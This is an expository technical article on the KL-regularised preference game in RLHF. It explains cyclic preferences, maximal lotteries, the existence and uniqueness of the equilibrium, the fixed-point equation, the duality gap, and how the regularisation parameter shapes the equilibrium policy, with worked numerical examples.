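# The KL-regularised preference game: RLHF as a zero-sum game between two policies

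## Background: preferences, the KL penalty and zero-sum games

The KL-regularised preference game is an objective for training language models on human judgements about which of two responses is better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), converts these judgements into a numerical reward and then trains the model to increase that reward without moving far from its starting point. In the preference game, two policies instead compete to produce the response that people prefer, without a numerical reward. One policy's gain is the other's loss, and each is penalised for moving away from the starting model. Researchers study this game partly because a group's pooled preferences can be cyclic (A over B, B over C and C over A), which no numerical reward can represent.

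### Prompts, responses and policies

A language model takes in a text, the prompt x, and produces another, the response y. It builds the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability at each step to every token that could come next. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. For theoretical purposes, then, a language model is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy and written π(y|x), or π(y) when the prompt is fixed.

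Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the standard training sequence. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example responses, usually written by human experts. RLHF comes next and needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which response in each pair a human labeller preferred. In one of their examples, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The labeller prefers a polite draft with an apology and a new deadline to a response that advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

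The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the fine-tuned model. It stays fixed during RLHF, which measures how far the policy being trained has moved from it. Some papers use μ or π_0 instead of π_ref.

### Reward-based RLHF and its solution

Reward-based RLHF fits a reward model to the recorded comparisons. The reward model gives each response a score R(x, y), and for each prompt the training then looks for the policy that maximises

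E[R(x, y)] − τ KL(π, π_ref).

The average E runs over responses drawn from π. The regularisation parameter τ > 0 sets the price of departing from the reference policy; other papers write β or 1/η for the same quantity. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under π, of the log-ratio of the two policies:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise (Gibbs' inequality). It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces. If π_ref gives each of two responses probability 1/2 and π always gives the first, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

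The KL penalty matters because a reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons. Its scores are unreliable for responses unlike those in the set, and a policy trained hard to maximise the scores tends to produce such responses.

This objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and define

π_R(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/τ).

Taking logarithms gives R(y) = τ log(π_R(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Substituting this into the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

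E[R(y)] − τ KL(π, π_ref) = τ log Z − τ KL(π, π_R).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π_R. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(R/τ) and rescaled so that the total is one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, contains this derivation. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits the result to Peters and Schaal (2007) and Go and colleagues (2023). The formula also appears in the economics of choice, where, as Zeng and colleagues explain, a penalty of this general kind can represent a person's limited capacity to process information.

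Suppose π_ref gives two responses equal probability, the first has a reward 0.2 higher, and τ is 0.1. The odds in favour of the first response become exp(2), about 7.4 to 1, so the optimal policy gives it 88% of the time, and the policy's KL divergence from π_ref is 0.33 nats. Z cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, so we can calculate these odds without it. This is useful because Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute exactly for a real language model.

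### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from comparisons to rewards takes an assumption. RLHF normally makes the one named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write P(y≻y') for the probability that a labeller prefers y to y'. The Bradley–Terry model sets

P(y≻y') = σ(R(y) − R(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ in this formula follows if the labeller perceives each reward with an independent error from the standard Gumbel distribution and picks the response that seems better. Training chooses the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

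The model forces preferences to be transitive. Since σ(z) exceeds 1/2 exactly when z is positive, a majority prefers A to B exactly when R(A) > R(B). If a majority also prefers B to C, then R(B) > R(C), so R(A) > R(C), and a majority must prefer A to C. The model also fixes the size of that majority, because the odds multiply. If two thirds of labellers prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, the odds are 2 to 1 in each case, so the odds for A over C must be 4 to 1, which means four fifths of labellers prefer A to C.

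*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) calls this a strong assumption, especially when the preferences come from many people with different views, which is normal in RLHF.

### General preferences and a three-annotator cycle

A general preference model drops the assumption. It is any function P that assigns a probability P(y≻y') to each pair of responses (for each prompt) and satisfies

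P(y≻y') + P(y'≻y) = 1.

Setting y' = y shows that a response has probability 1/2 against itself. Nothing else restricts P, and the Bradley–Terry model is one special case. P may describe the preferences of a population, where P(y≻y') is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y', or those of another language model instructed to compare two responses.

Averaging extends the definition from responses to policies. To compare π with π', draw a response from each, independently, and take the average of P:

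P(π≻π') = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) π'(y') P(y≻y').

When there are many prompts, we also average over them to get a single number, the win rate of π against π'. The win rate is linear in each policy, so a policy that follows π_1 half the time and π_2 the other half has a win rate midway between theirs. Much of the later mathematics depends on this linearity.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of preferences that no reward can reproduce. Three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt, and each ranking is consistent.

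| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | y1's rival y3 | y2 | y1 |
| Middle | y1 | y3 | y2 |
| Worst | y2 | y1 | y3 |

Annotator 1 thus ranks y3 first, then y1, then y2. Pick one of the three annotators at random and ask for a comparison. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer y1 to y2, annotators 2 and 3 prefer y2 to y3, and annotators 1 and 2 prefer y3 to y1. So

P(y1≻y2) = P(y2≻y3) = P(y3≻y1) = 2/3.

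No reward function can represent these majority preferences, because it would need R(y1) > R(y2) > R(y3) > R(y1). The Bradley–Terry model would predict from the first two majorities that four fifths of annotators prefer y1 to y3, but only one third do. Voting theorists call such a cycle of majorities the Condorcet paradox. How often real preference data contain such cycles is an empirical question.

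### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

If every response loses to some other response, "the best response" has no obvious meaning. Game theory supplies one.

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player chooses a strategy without seeing the other's choice, and whatever one player gains the other loses. A single payoff therefore describes the game, with the max-player trying to raise it and the min-player trying to lower it. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, which may put all its probability on one action. If the actions are responses, a mixed strategy is a policy.

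A best response to an opponent's strategy is a strategy that does at least as well against it as any other. ("Response" here is the game-theoretic term, not a model's output.) A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. For any finite table of payoffs A(i, j), with the max-player mixing over rows according to p and the min-player mixing over columns according to q,

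max over p of min over q of Σ p_i q_j A(i, j) = min over q of max over p of Σ p_i q_j A(i, j).

The common number is the value of the game, and strategies that attain the two sides form a Nash equilibrium. A player with the right mixed strategy can announce it in advance without doing worse. In the three-annotator cycle, a max-player who has to announce a single response always meets the one that beats it, and wins only 1/3 of the time. If the min-player has to announce first, the max-player wins 2/3 of the time. The order of play stops mattering only when the players can randomise. Maurice Sion extended the theorem in 1958 to payoffs that are concave in the max-player's strategy and convex in the min-player's, which covers games with penalty terms as well as those defined by a payoff table alone.

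### The preference game without a penalty

Munos and colleagues start from the objective

max over π of min over π' of P(π≻π').

The max-player receives P(π≻π') and the min-player receives 1 − P(π≻π'). These payoffs sum to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's best strategy. An equilibrium of this game, which has no KL terms, is called an original equilibrium.

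The game's value is 1/2 because the game is symmetric. Whatever policy π the max-player chooses, the min-player can copy it and hold the payoff to P(π≻π) = 1/2, so the max-player cannot guarantee more than 1/2. By the same argument, the min-player cannot guarantee a payoff below 1/2. By the minimax theorem, the best payoffs the two players can guarantee are equal, so both are 1/2. Therefore, even if preferences are not transitive, some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy and is a best response to itself.

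In the three-annotator cycle, that policy is the uniform mixture, which gives each response with probability 1/3. It wins against y1 with probability (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2, and the same is true against y2 and y3. It is the only solution. A policy with weights p1, p2 and p3 wins at least half the time against y1 only if p3 ≥ p2, against y2 only if p1 ≥ p3, and against y3 only if p2 ≥ p1. All three conditions hold only if the weights are equal.

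When the majorities in a cycle are unequal, the equilibrium weights are unequal too. If P(y1≻y2) = 0.8 and P(y2≻y3) = P(y3≻y1) = 0.6, the equilibrium gives y1 and y2 probability 1/5 each and y3 probability 3/5. The equilibrium can also give a response zero probability. In a four-option example from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024), it puts probability 1/3 on each of the three options that form a cycle and none on the fourth.

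The equilibrium of the original game follows majorities and randomises when they conflict, rather than giving each group in a divided population a share in proportion to its size. Swamy and colleagues motivate the game partly with a population split into two halves, where a small error in a reward model can leave one half with nothing it likes. But when two options tie exactly, every mixture of them is an equilibrium, including always picking the same one. If 51% prefer the first option, the only equilibrium picks it every time.

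### Earlier names for the same solution

Voting theory reached this solution decades before anyone applied it to language models. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace it to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who proposed it independently and studied it in more detail in 1984. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. Voters rank the candidates, and the margin between two candidates is the share of voters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over candidates whose expected margin against every other distribution is zero or more. The margin is 2P − 1, so the definition matches the original equilibrium. Kreweras's version used only the sign of each margin. That makes no difference in the three-annotator cycle, but in the example with majorities of 0.8 and 0.6 it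 would give each response a probability of 1/3.

If one candidate beats every other by a majority (a Condorcet winner), the maximal lottery picks that candidate for certain. Brandl and colleagues also prove that, within a broad class of rules that may randomise, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Population-consistency means that if two separate groups of voters would both accept a lottery, the combined group accepts it too. Composition-consistency applies to near-copies of a candidate, which voters always rank next to each other. Adding copies of one candidate must not change the probabilities of the others, and the copies must split their combined probability as they would if they were the only candidates. The proof represents an electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each preference. *Consistent Probabilistic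 Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the result to elections with finitely many voters.

The idea entered machine learning through dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees only which one wins. Most early work assumed a Condorcet winner. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped this assumption by allowing random choice, and named the solution the von Neumann winner. They also let policies duel in settings where the better action depends on context, such as a search engine's user and query. They compared their solution with two older substitutes for a Condorcet winner: the Copeland winner, which wins the most pairwise contests, and the Borda winner, which has the highest chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Adding identical copies of an action can change either of these, but not the von Neumann winner. This matters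 because a large collection of policies may contain many duplicates.

Swamy and colleagues use a third name, minimax winner, and credit the concept to Kreweras, Fishburn, Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1973). Ye and colleagues apply both machine-learning names to the equilibrium of a game between two language models. However, their game adds a KL penalty for each player, as does the main game in Munos and colleagues.

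## The objective and what can be proved about it

The regularised preference game adds a KL penalty for each player to the win rate. Its payoff is

J(π1, π2) = P(π1≻π2) − τ KL(π1, π_ref) + τ KL(π2, π_ref).

The max-player chooses π1 to raise J, and the min-player chooses π2 to lower it. The first term is the win rate of π1 against π2. The second term penalises the max-player by τ for every nat of divergence from the reference policy, and the third penalises the min-player at the same rate. The third term has a plus sign because the min-player is trying to lower J, so a penalty on that player must raise it. When there are many prompts, we average all three terms over them.

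Suppose 70% of labellers prefer response A to response B, the reference policy gives each half the time, and τ is 0.1. If the max-player always gives A and the min-player plays the reference policy, the win rate is 0.6, the average of 0.5 (A against A) and 0.7 (A against B). The max-player's divergence is 0.69 nats, so its penalty is 0.07 and J is about 0.53. If the min-player also switches to always giving A, the win rate falls to 0.5, the two penalties cancel, and J is 0.5. J is not a probability, because a large enough divergence can push it below 0 or above 1.

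Munos and colleagues also define the payoff for a single pair of responses. If the max-player produces y and the min-player produces y', the regularised preference is

P(y≻y') − τ log(π1(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log(π2(y')/π_ref(y')).

Averaging this over both players' responses gives J. The single-pair version matters in practice because we can compute the probability a language model assigns to a response it has just produced, but we cannot sum over all possible responses to get the exact KL divergence.

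As in reward-based RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy where the learned model is more reliable. Munos and colleagues point out that developers may also want the policy to stay near one they already know is safe. Ye and colleagues add that human labellers make mistakes and may not be representative, so even direct human feedback does not justify following P without limit.

The KL penalty applies to both players. If it applied only to the max-player, the min-player could search for winning responses anywhere, including where the preference model is least reliable, and the max-player would then train against those responses. The game would also lose the symmetry that most of the results below depend on. The min-player's penalty does not depend on π1, so it does not change the max-player's best response to a given opponent. Each player in effect maximises its own win rate minus its own penalty.

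### Where the formulation comes from

Munos and colleagues introduced the regularised preference model in December 2023 and proved that its game has exactly one equilibrium. In February 2024, Ye and colleagues wrote the objective as a contest between a max-player and a min-player and studied how to learn its solution from data. Munos and colleagues write the penalty weight as τ and the reference policy as μ, while Ye and colleagues write them as 1/η and π_0. The notation here follows *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

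The penalty structure is older than its use in RLHF. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) analyses two-player games in which each player incurs a KL penalty for departing from an anchor policy, and the anchors and penalty weights can differ between players. Perolat and colleagues used a more similar penalty in 2021 and 2022. As *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) explains, their method subtracts a multiple of the player's own log-ratio from the reward and adds the same multiple of the opponent's, which gives the two log-ratio terms in the single-pair formula above. They proved that the modified game has a single fixed point for any reference policy, and their method reached human-level play in the board game Stratego.

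Munos and colleagues cite this work among related methods. Their contribution was to use a general preference model as the payoff and the language model's starting policy as the reference. The responses in J do not have to be text. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same objective for diffusion models, which generate an output by removing noise in steps.

### Symmetry and the value of the game

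Exchanging the players' policies gives

J(π2, π1) = P(π2≻π1) − τ KL(π2, π_ref) + τ KL(π1, π_ref).

Each penalty appears in J(π1, π2) with one sign and in J(π2, π1) with the other. Adding the two expressions therefore removes the penalties and leaves P(π1≻π2) + P(π2≻π1), so

J(π1, π2) + J(π2, π1) = 1.

If we treat J(π1, π2) as the max-player's payoff and J(π2, π1) as the min-player's, the game is constant-sum because the two always add up to 1. As before, subtracting 1/2 from each payoff makes it zero-sum.

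When both players use the same policy π, they incur the same penalty, so J(π, π) = 1/2. The copying argument for the game without a penalty therefore still works, and the value of the game is 1/2 for every τ and every reference policy.

The value is still 1/2 whatever form the penalty takes, provided the same penalty applies to both players. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* for any strongly convex penalty (one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic) in place of the KL divergence. Their proof covers a class of preference models built from a numerical description of each response, but the copying argument needs only the symmetry.

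### Existence and uniqueness

If the set of responses is finite, the game has an equilibrium by Sion's minimax theorem. The win rate is linear in each policy and KL divergence is convex, so subtracting τ KL(π1, π_ref) makes J concave in π1, and adding τ KL(π2, π_ref) makes it convex in π2. Neither player would use a response that π_ref never produces, because the penalty would be infinite, so we can exclude policies that do. The remaining policies form a closed and bounded convex set on which J is continuous, so the theorem applies.

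*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which proposes a sequential game as an alternative, attributes both the existence and uniqueness of the equilibrium to the concave-convex objective. However, a concave-convex objective alone does not guarantee uniqueness. Without the KL penalties, J is linear in each policy and therefore still concave-convex, but two tied responses give infinitely many equilibria. The KL terms ensure uniqueness by making the concavity and convexity strict.

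Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness with a condition that J. B. Rosen published in 1965. It uses the gradient of each player's payoff, that is, the rate at which the payoff changes as the player makes a particular response more likely. For the max-player and response y, this is

P(y≻π2) − τ log(π1(y)/π_ref(y)),

apart from a constant that is the same for every response. The min-player's gradient has the same form with the policies exchanged.

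Now take any two pairs of policies, (π1, π2) and (ρ1, ρ2). For each player, multiply the change in the gradient between the pairs by the change in that player's policy, response by response, and add everything up. The preference terms in this sum are

P(π1≻π2) + P(π2≻π1) + P(ρ1≻ρ2) + P(ρ2≻ρ1)

minus

P(π1≻ρ2) + P(ρ2≻π1) + P(ρ1≻π2) + P(π2≻ρ1).

Both lines equal 2, so the preferences cancel, whatever P is. The penalty terms leave

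−τ [KL(π1, ρ1) + KL(ρ1, π1) + KL(π2, ρ2) + KL(ρ2, π2)].

This sum is negative unless the two pairs are identical. At an equilibrium, neither player gains by moving a little way towards any other policy, including their own policy in the other pair. If both pairs are equilibria, this condition gives four inequalities, one for each player at each equilibrium, and adding them shows that the sum is at least zero. All four divergences must therefore be zero, so the two equilibria are the same. When τ is zero, the whole expression is zero and the argument does not rule out multiple equilibria, which is consistent with the example of two tied responses.

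The proof treats a policy as a table of probabilities that can take any values adding up to 1. J is concave in the max-player's probabilities, but not generally in the weights of the neural network that produces them. The uniqueness result therefore gives training a single target but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

### One policy for both players

The two players use the same policy at equilibrium. Ye and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose (π1*, π2*) is an equilibrium and the two policies differ. Because the game is symmetric, the players could swap policies and each would still be playing a best response, so (π2*, π1*) would be a second equilibrium. This contradicts the uniqueness of the equilibrium, so π1* = π2*, and we can write π* for both.

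A developer ends up with one model to deploy, and need not choose between a "max" model and a "min" model. As Lee and colleagues put it, what the learner ultimately wants is the max-player's policy, because that is the one people will use. The result also saves memory during training. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, note that algorithms for games generally keep a separate policy for each player, which is expensive when each policy is a language model with billions of parameters. In a symmetric game one model can play against itself. (During data collection it can still help to give the players different tasks.)

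Ye and colleagues also show that the equilibrium of the game averaged over prompts is an equilibrium for each prompt separately. If a player's policy were not a best response on some prompt, the player could raise their average payoff by changing the policy on that prompt alone. This is why most proofs in this field fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. The result again assumes that players can choose probabilities freely, whereas training a real model on one prompt also changes its responses to others.

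### The fixed-point equation

If the min-player's policy π2 is fixed, the max-player faces an ordinary reward-based problem. The reward of a response is its win rate against the opponent, R(y) = P(y≻π2), and the penalty is the usual one. The exact solution for reward-based RLHF therefore gives the best response:

π1(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻π2)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻π2)/τ).

At equilibrium both players use π*, which is a best response to itself. So

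π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻π*)/τ),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1".

This has the same form as the reward-based formula, except that π* appears on both sides. With a fixed reward, we know every R(y) in advance and can write down the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses. In the game, the reward of a response depends on how often the opponent gives every other response, and the opponent's policy is the one we are trying to find. The formula is therefore a condition that π* must satisfy, and finding π* generally takes an algorithm.

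We can see the difference in the cycle with unequal majorities, where P(y1≻y2) = 0.8 and P(y2≻y3) = P(y3≻y1) = 0.6. Here the reference policy is uniform and τ is 0.1.

| | Win rate against π_ref | Probability in the best response to π_ref | Probability in π* | Win rate against π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.57 | 56% | 39% | 0.51 |
| y2 | 0.43 | 15% | 17% | 0.43 |
| y3 | 0.50 | 29% | 44% | 0.52 |

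Against the reference policy, y1 has the highest win rate because it beats y2 so often. If we treated these win rates as fixed rewards, the optimal policy would give y1 more than half the time. But y3 does well against an opponent that gives y1 that often, so the reward of y3 rises. The fourth column shows the probabilities at which these adjustments balance, where y3 has both the highest win rate and the highest probability. Repeatedly substituting the new policy into the right-hand side of the formula does not always lead to this balance, because with a small τ the policies can circle around it indefinitely.

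Self-reference has no effect when there are only two possible responses. In the earlier example, where 70% prefer A to B, A's win rate is 0.2 higher than B's against any mixture of A and B. So π* is the policy that a fixed reward difference of 0.2 would produce, and it gives A 88% of the time.

The formula also shows that π* gives some probability to every response that π_ref can produce, since an exponential is never zero. Unlike the original equilibrium, which picks a Condorcet winner with certainty, the regularised equilibrium randomises whenever the reference policy does. Ye and colleagues count this as an advantage because language models generate text by random sampling.

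Horwitz and colleagues write the condition in logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities that a neural network produces. The logit of each response at equilibrium is its logit under the reference policy plus P(y≻π*)/τ. A general two-player game would have a separate equation for each player, each containing the other's policy, but here the identity P(y≻y') + P(y'≻y) = 1 merges the two into one. They call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. Players with no reason to prefer any action choose uniformly at random in the usual logit version, but would follow the reference policy in the preference game.

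### What π* guarantees about win rates

Since π* is an equilibrium policy and the value of the game is 1/2, J(π*, π') is at least 1/2 for every policy π'. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

P(π*≻π') ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π*, π_ref) − τ KL(π', π_ref).

If π' is the reference policy, the last term is zero, so π* beats the reference policy by a margin of at least τ KL(π*, π_ref), unless the two are identical. The same inequality implies that π* wins at least half the time against any policy whose divergence from the reference is no greater than that of π*.

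A policy further from the reference can beat π*. In the two-response example, the policy that always gives A wins against π* 52.4% of the time, but its divergence from the reference is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.33 for π*. π* is still the equilibrium because the penalty for the extra divergence is larger than the gain in win rate.

Zhang and colleagues state the guarantee with this qualification: π* has a win rate of at least one half against any policy "if the KL divergence terms are negligible". They are not always negligible. In one of their calculations, Ye and colleagues found an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two instruction-tuned models of the Gemma family, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 2 billion. If a rival were that far from the reference policy, even a τ of 0.001 would lower the guaranteed win rate by 0.46. The inequality would then say almost nothing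 about that rival, unless π* were itself far from the reference. (It would not follow that the rival wins. Most policies at that distance are probably bad ones.)

An exact formula is also available. Ye and colleagues use a lemma on how much a policy loses by differing from the optimum of a KL-penalised reward problem: the loss is exactly τ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. The policy π* is optimal for the reward P(y≻π*), so the lemma gives

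P(π*≻π') = 1/2 + τ KL(π*, π_ref) − τ KL(π', π_ref) + τ KL(π', π*).

The inequality simply drops the last term. A rival therefore beats π* only if its divergence from the reference exceeds the sum of two other divergences, that of π* from the reference and that of the rival from π*. Against the reference policy the formula becomes

P(π*≻π_ref) = 1/2 + τ [KL(π*, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π*)].

In the two-response example, the inequality guarantees a win rate of 53.3% against the reference policy, while the true figure is 57.6%.

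*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) examines how well the equilibrium serves people on average. It uses distortion, the worst-case factor by which a rule's average welfare falls short of the best possible. The paper shows that, when the rule sees only anonymous comparisons generated by Bradley–Terry models, the original equilibrium has the smallest distortion any rule can achieve, up to lower-order terms. The regularised equilibrium has the same guarantee for any τ and any reference policy, but only in comparison with policies whose divergence from the reference is no larger than its own. This restriction is reasonable because the penalty is meant to keep the model near the reference, but it means the regularised equilibrium's guarantee does not cover better policies that lie further away.

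### The duality gap

Training produces an approximation to π*, so researchers need a measure of how good the approximation is. The duality gap of a pair of policies is

Gap(π1, π2) = max over π of J(π, π2) − min over π of J(π1, π).

The first term is the most the max-player could obtain against π2, and the second is the lowest payoff the min-player could force on π1. Their difference is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other's policy stays fixed. This gap is never negative, and it is zero only at equilibrium. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the same measure for multi-step games, where it describes how far an optimal opponent could exploit the learned policies.

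Because the game is symmetric, we can measure each policy separately. Lee and colleagues define the gap of a single policy π as

1/2 − min over π' of J(π, π').

This is the amount by which the policy's guaranteed payoff falls short of the value of the game. Ye and colleagues call a policy ε-optimal for the max-player if this shortfall is at most ε. Now let the min-player use the same policy. The identity J(π1, π2) = 1 − J(π2, π1) turns the max-player's best payoff against π into 1 minus the worst payoff of π, so

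Gap(π, π) = 1 − 2 min over π' of J(π, π').

The result is exactly twice the single-policy gap. An ε-optimal max-player therefore gives a duality gap of at most 2ε, and this guarantee doesn't require training a second policy. Zhang and colleagues report the two-sided gap, while Lee and colleagues report the single-policy gap, so any comparison of their bounds must account for the factor of 2.

Playing π against itself earns 1/2. By the lemma that gave the exact win rate, switching to the best response, BR(π), would earn τ KL(π, BR(π)) more. This gain is the single-policy gap, and it is zero exactly when π satisfies the fixed-point equation. In the two-response example, BR(π) is π* for every π. The reference policy has a gap of 0.043, and the policy that always gives A has a gap of 0.013. The always-A policy beats π* in a direct comparison, but it is not an equilibrium of the regularised game.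 Nobody can compute BR(π) exactly for a real language model, because its formula contains Z, so researchers mainly bound the gap in theorems or calculate it in small test games.

A bound on the gap still says something concrete about the model. An ε-optimal policy π satisfies the same win-rate inequality as π*, with its own divergence in place of that of π* and with ε subtracted:

P(π≻π') ≥ 1/2 − ε + τ KL(π, π_ref) − τ KL(π', π_ref).

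A policy with a small gap must also be close to π*. Against π*, the payoff J(π, π*) is 1/2 − τ KL(π, π*), and the worst payoff of π is at most this. So if the gap is at most ε, KL(π, π*) is at most ε/τ. With τ = 0.1, a policy with a gap of 0.01 is within 0.1 nats of the equilibrium.

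## What the regularisation parameter and the reference policy do

To set up the regularised preference game, a developer needs a value of τ and a reference policy as well as the preferences. Ye and colleagues relate τ to how far the developer trusts the preference model. A developer who trusts it can set τ low and let the policy follow it, while one who doubts it can set τ high to keep the policy near the reference. They add that in practice people usually choose τ by trying several values.

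### How far a response's probability can move

At equilibrium the max-player's win rate is 1/2 and its penalty is τ KL(π*, π_ref). By the solution of the reward-based problem, the most a player can earn against a fixed opponent is τ log Z. So τ log Z = 1/2 − τ KL(π*, π_ref), and substituting this into the fixed-point equation gives

log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = (P(y≻π*) − 1/2)/τ + K, where K = KL(π*, π_ref).

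A response is therefore more likely under π* than under the reference policy exactly when its win rate against π* is above 1/2 − τK.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the log-ratios of two responses can differ by at most 1/τ. With τ = 1, training can multiply the odds between two responses by at most e, about 2.7. With τ = 0.1 the limit is exp(10), about 22,000, and with τ = 0.02 it is exp(50), which is hardly a limit. A Bradley–Terry reward can be arbitrarily large, so reward-based RLHF has no such bound unless the developer caps the reward.

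The divergence of the whole policy from the reference is also limited. The win rate of π* against the reference policy is exactly 1/2 + τ[K + KL(π_ref, π*)], where K is the divergence of π* from the reference. A win rate cannot exceed 1 and KL(π_ref, π*) cannot be negative, so K is at most 0.5/τ. This limit applies to the complete response, whatever its length. With τ = 0.008, K is at most 62.5 nats, which averages about 0.06 nats per token in a 1,000-token response.

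### The three-annotator cycle at different values of τ

In the three-annotator cycle, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each with probability 2/3. The win rates against a policy π are

P(y1≻π) = 1/2 + (π(y2) − π(y3))/6,

P(y2≻π) = 1/2 + (π(y3) − π(y1))/6,

P(y3≻π) = 1/2 + (π(y1) − π(y2))/6.

Suppose the reference policy gives the three responses probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We solve the fixed-point equation numerically with these win rates for several values of τ and get the following equilibria (rounded, so some rows do not add up to exactly 1).

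| τ | π*(y1) | π*(y2) | π*(y3) | Win rate of y2 against π* | KL(π*, π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 0.008 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

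The log-ratio formula reproduces any entry. For y2 at τ = 0.1, the unrounded win rate is 0.437 and K is 0.087, so the log-ratio is (0.437 − 0.5)/0.1 + 0.087, or about −0.54. Multiplying the reference probability of 0.3 by exp(−0.54) gives 0.17.

As τ decreases, the probability of y2 first falls and then rises. Against the reference policy, y2 does badly because it is mostly compared with y1, which beats it, and rarely with y3, which it beats. When τ is large, this disadvantage has little effect. As τ falls towards 0.1, the formula divides almost the same disadvantage by a smaller number, and y2 loses nearly half its probability. Meanwhile, y3 becomes more likely because it beats y1, the most common response. Once y3 is common and y1 is becoming less so, y2 is compared more often with a response it beats. Below a τ of about 0.09, this improvement outweighs the effect of the smaller divisor,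 and the probability of y2 rises until all three responses are equally likely. The probability of y1 rises to about 0.65 near τ = 0.2 and then falls to 1/3.

So a developer cannot always predict the effect of a large change in τ from the effect of a small one. In this example, someone who lowered τ from 1 to 0.1 would see y2 disappearing and might wrongly conclude that labellers dislike it.

The divergence from the reference is better behaved, because lowering τ can never reduce it. Take a higher value a and a lower value b, with equilibria π_a and π_b and divergences K_a and K_b. Each equilibrium has a guaranteed win rate against the other:

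P(π_a≻π_b) ≥ 1/2 + a(K_a − K_b) and P(π_b≻π_a) ≥ 1/2 + b(K_b − K_a).

The two win rates add up to 1, so (a − b)(K_a − K_b) cannot be positive. Since a is greater than b, K_a is at most K_b.

### What happens as τ becomes very large

As τ grows, π* approaches the reference policy, because the bound K ≤ 0.5/τ goes to zero. The log-ratio for each response also goes to zero. No two log-ratios differ by more than 1/τ, and they cannot all be positive or all be negative, because each policy's probabilities add up to 1. Each log-ratio therefore lies between −1/τ and 1/τ.

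These bounds hold for any preferences, so they are often loose. In the cycle with τ = 1, the bound on K is 0.5 nats and the true value is 0.001.

### What happens as τ approaches zero

As τ approaches zero, π* approaches an equilibrium of the unregularised game. If there are several, it approaches the one nearest to the reference policy in KL divergence.

To prove this, suppose that there are finitely many responses and that the reference policy can produce all of them. Let π_0 be any original equilibrium. No policy beats an original equilibrium more than half the time, so P(π*≻π_0) is at most 1/2. Putting π_0 into the exact win-rate formula for π* then gives

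KL(π*, π_ref) + KL(π_0, π*) ≤ KL(π_0, π_ref).

So for every τ, π* is at least as close to the reference policy as any original equilibrium is.

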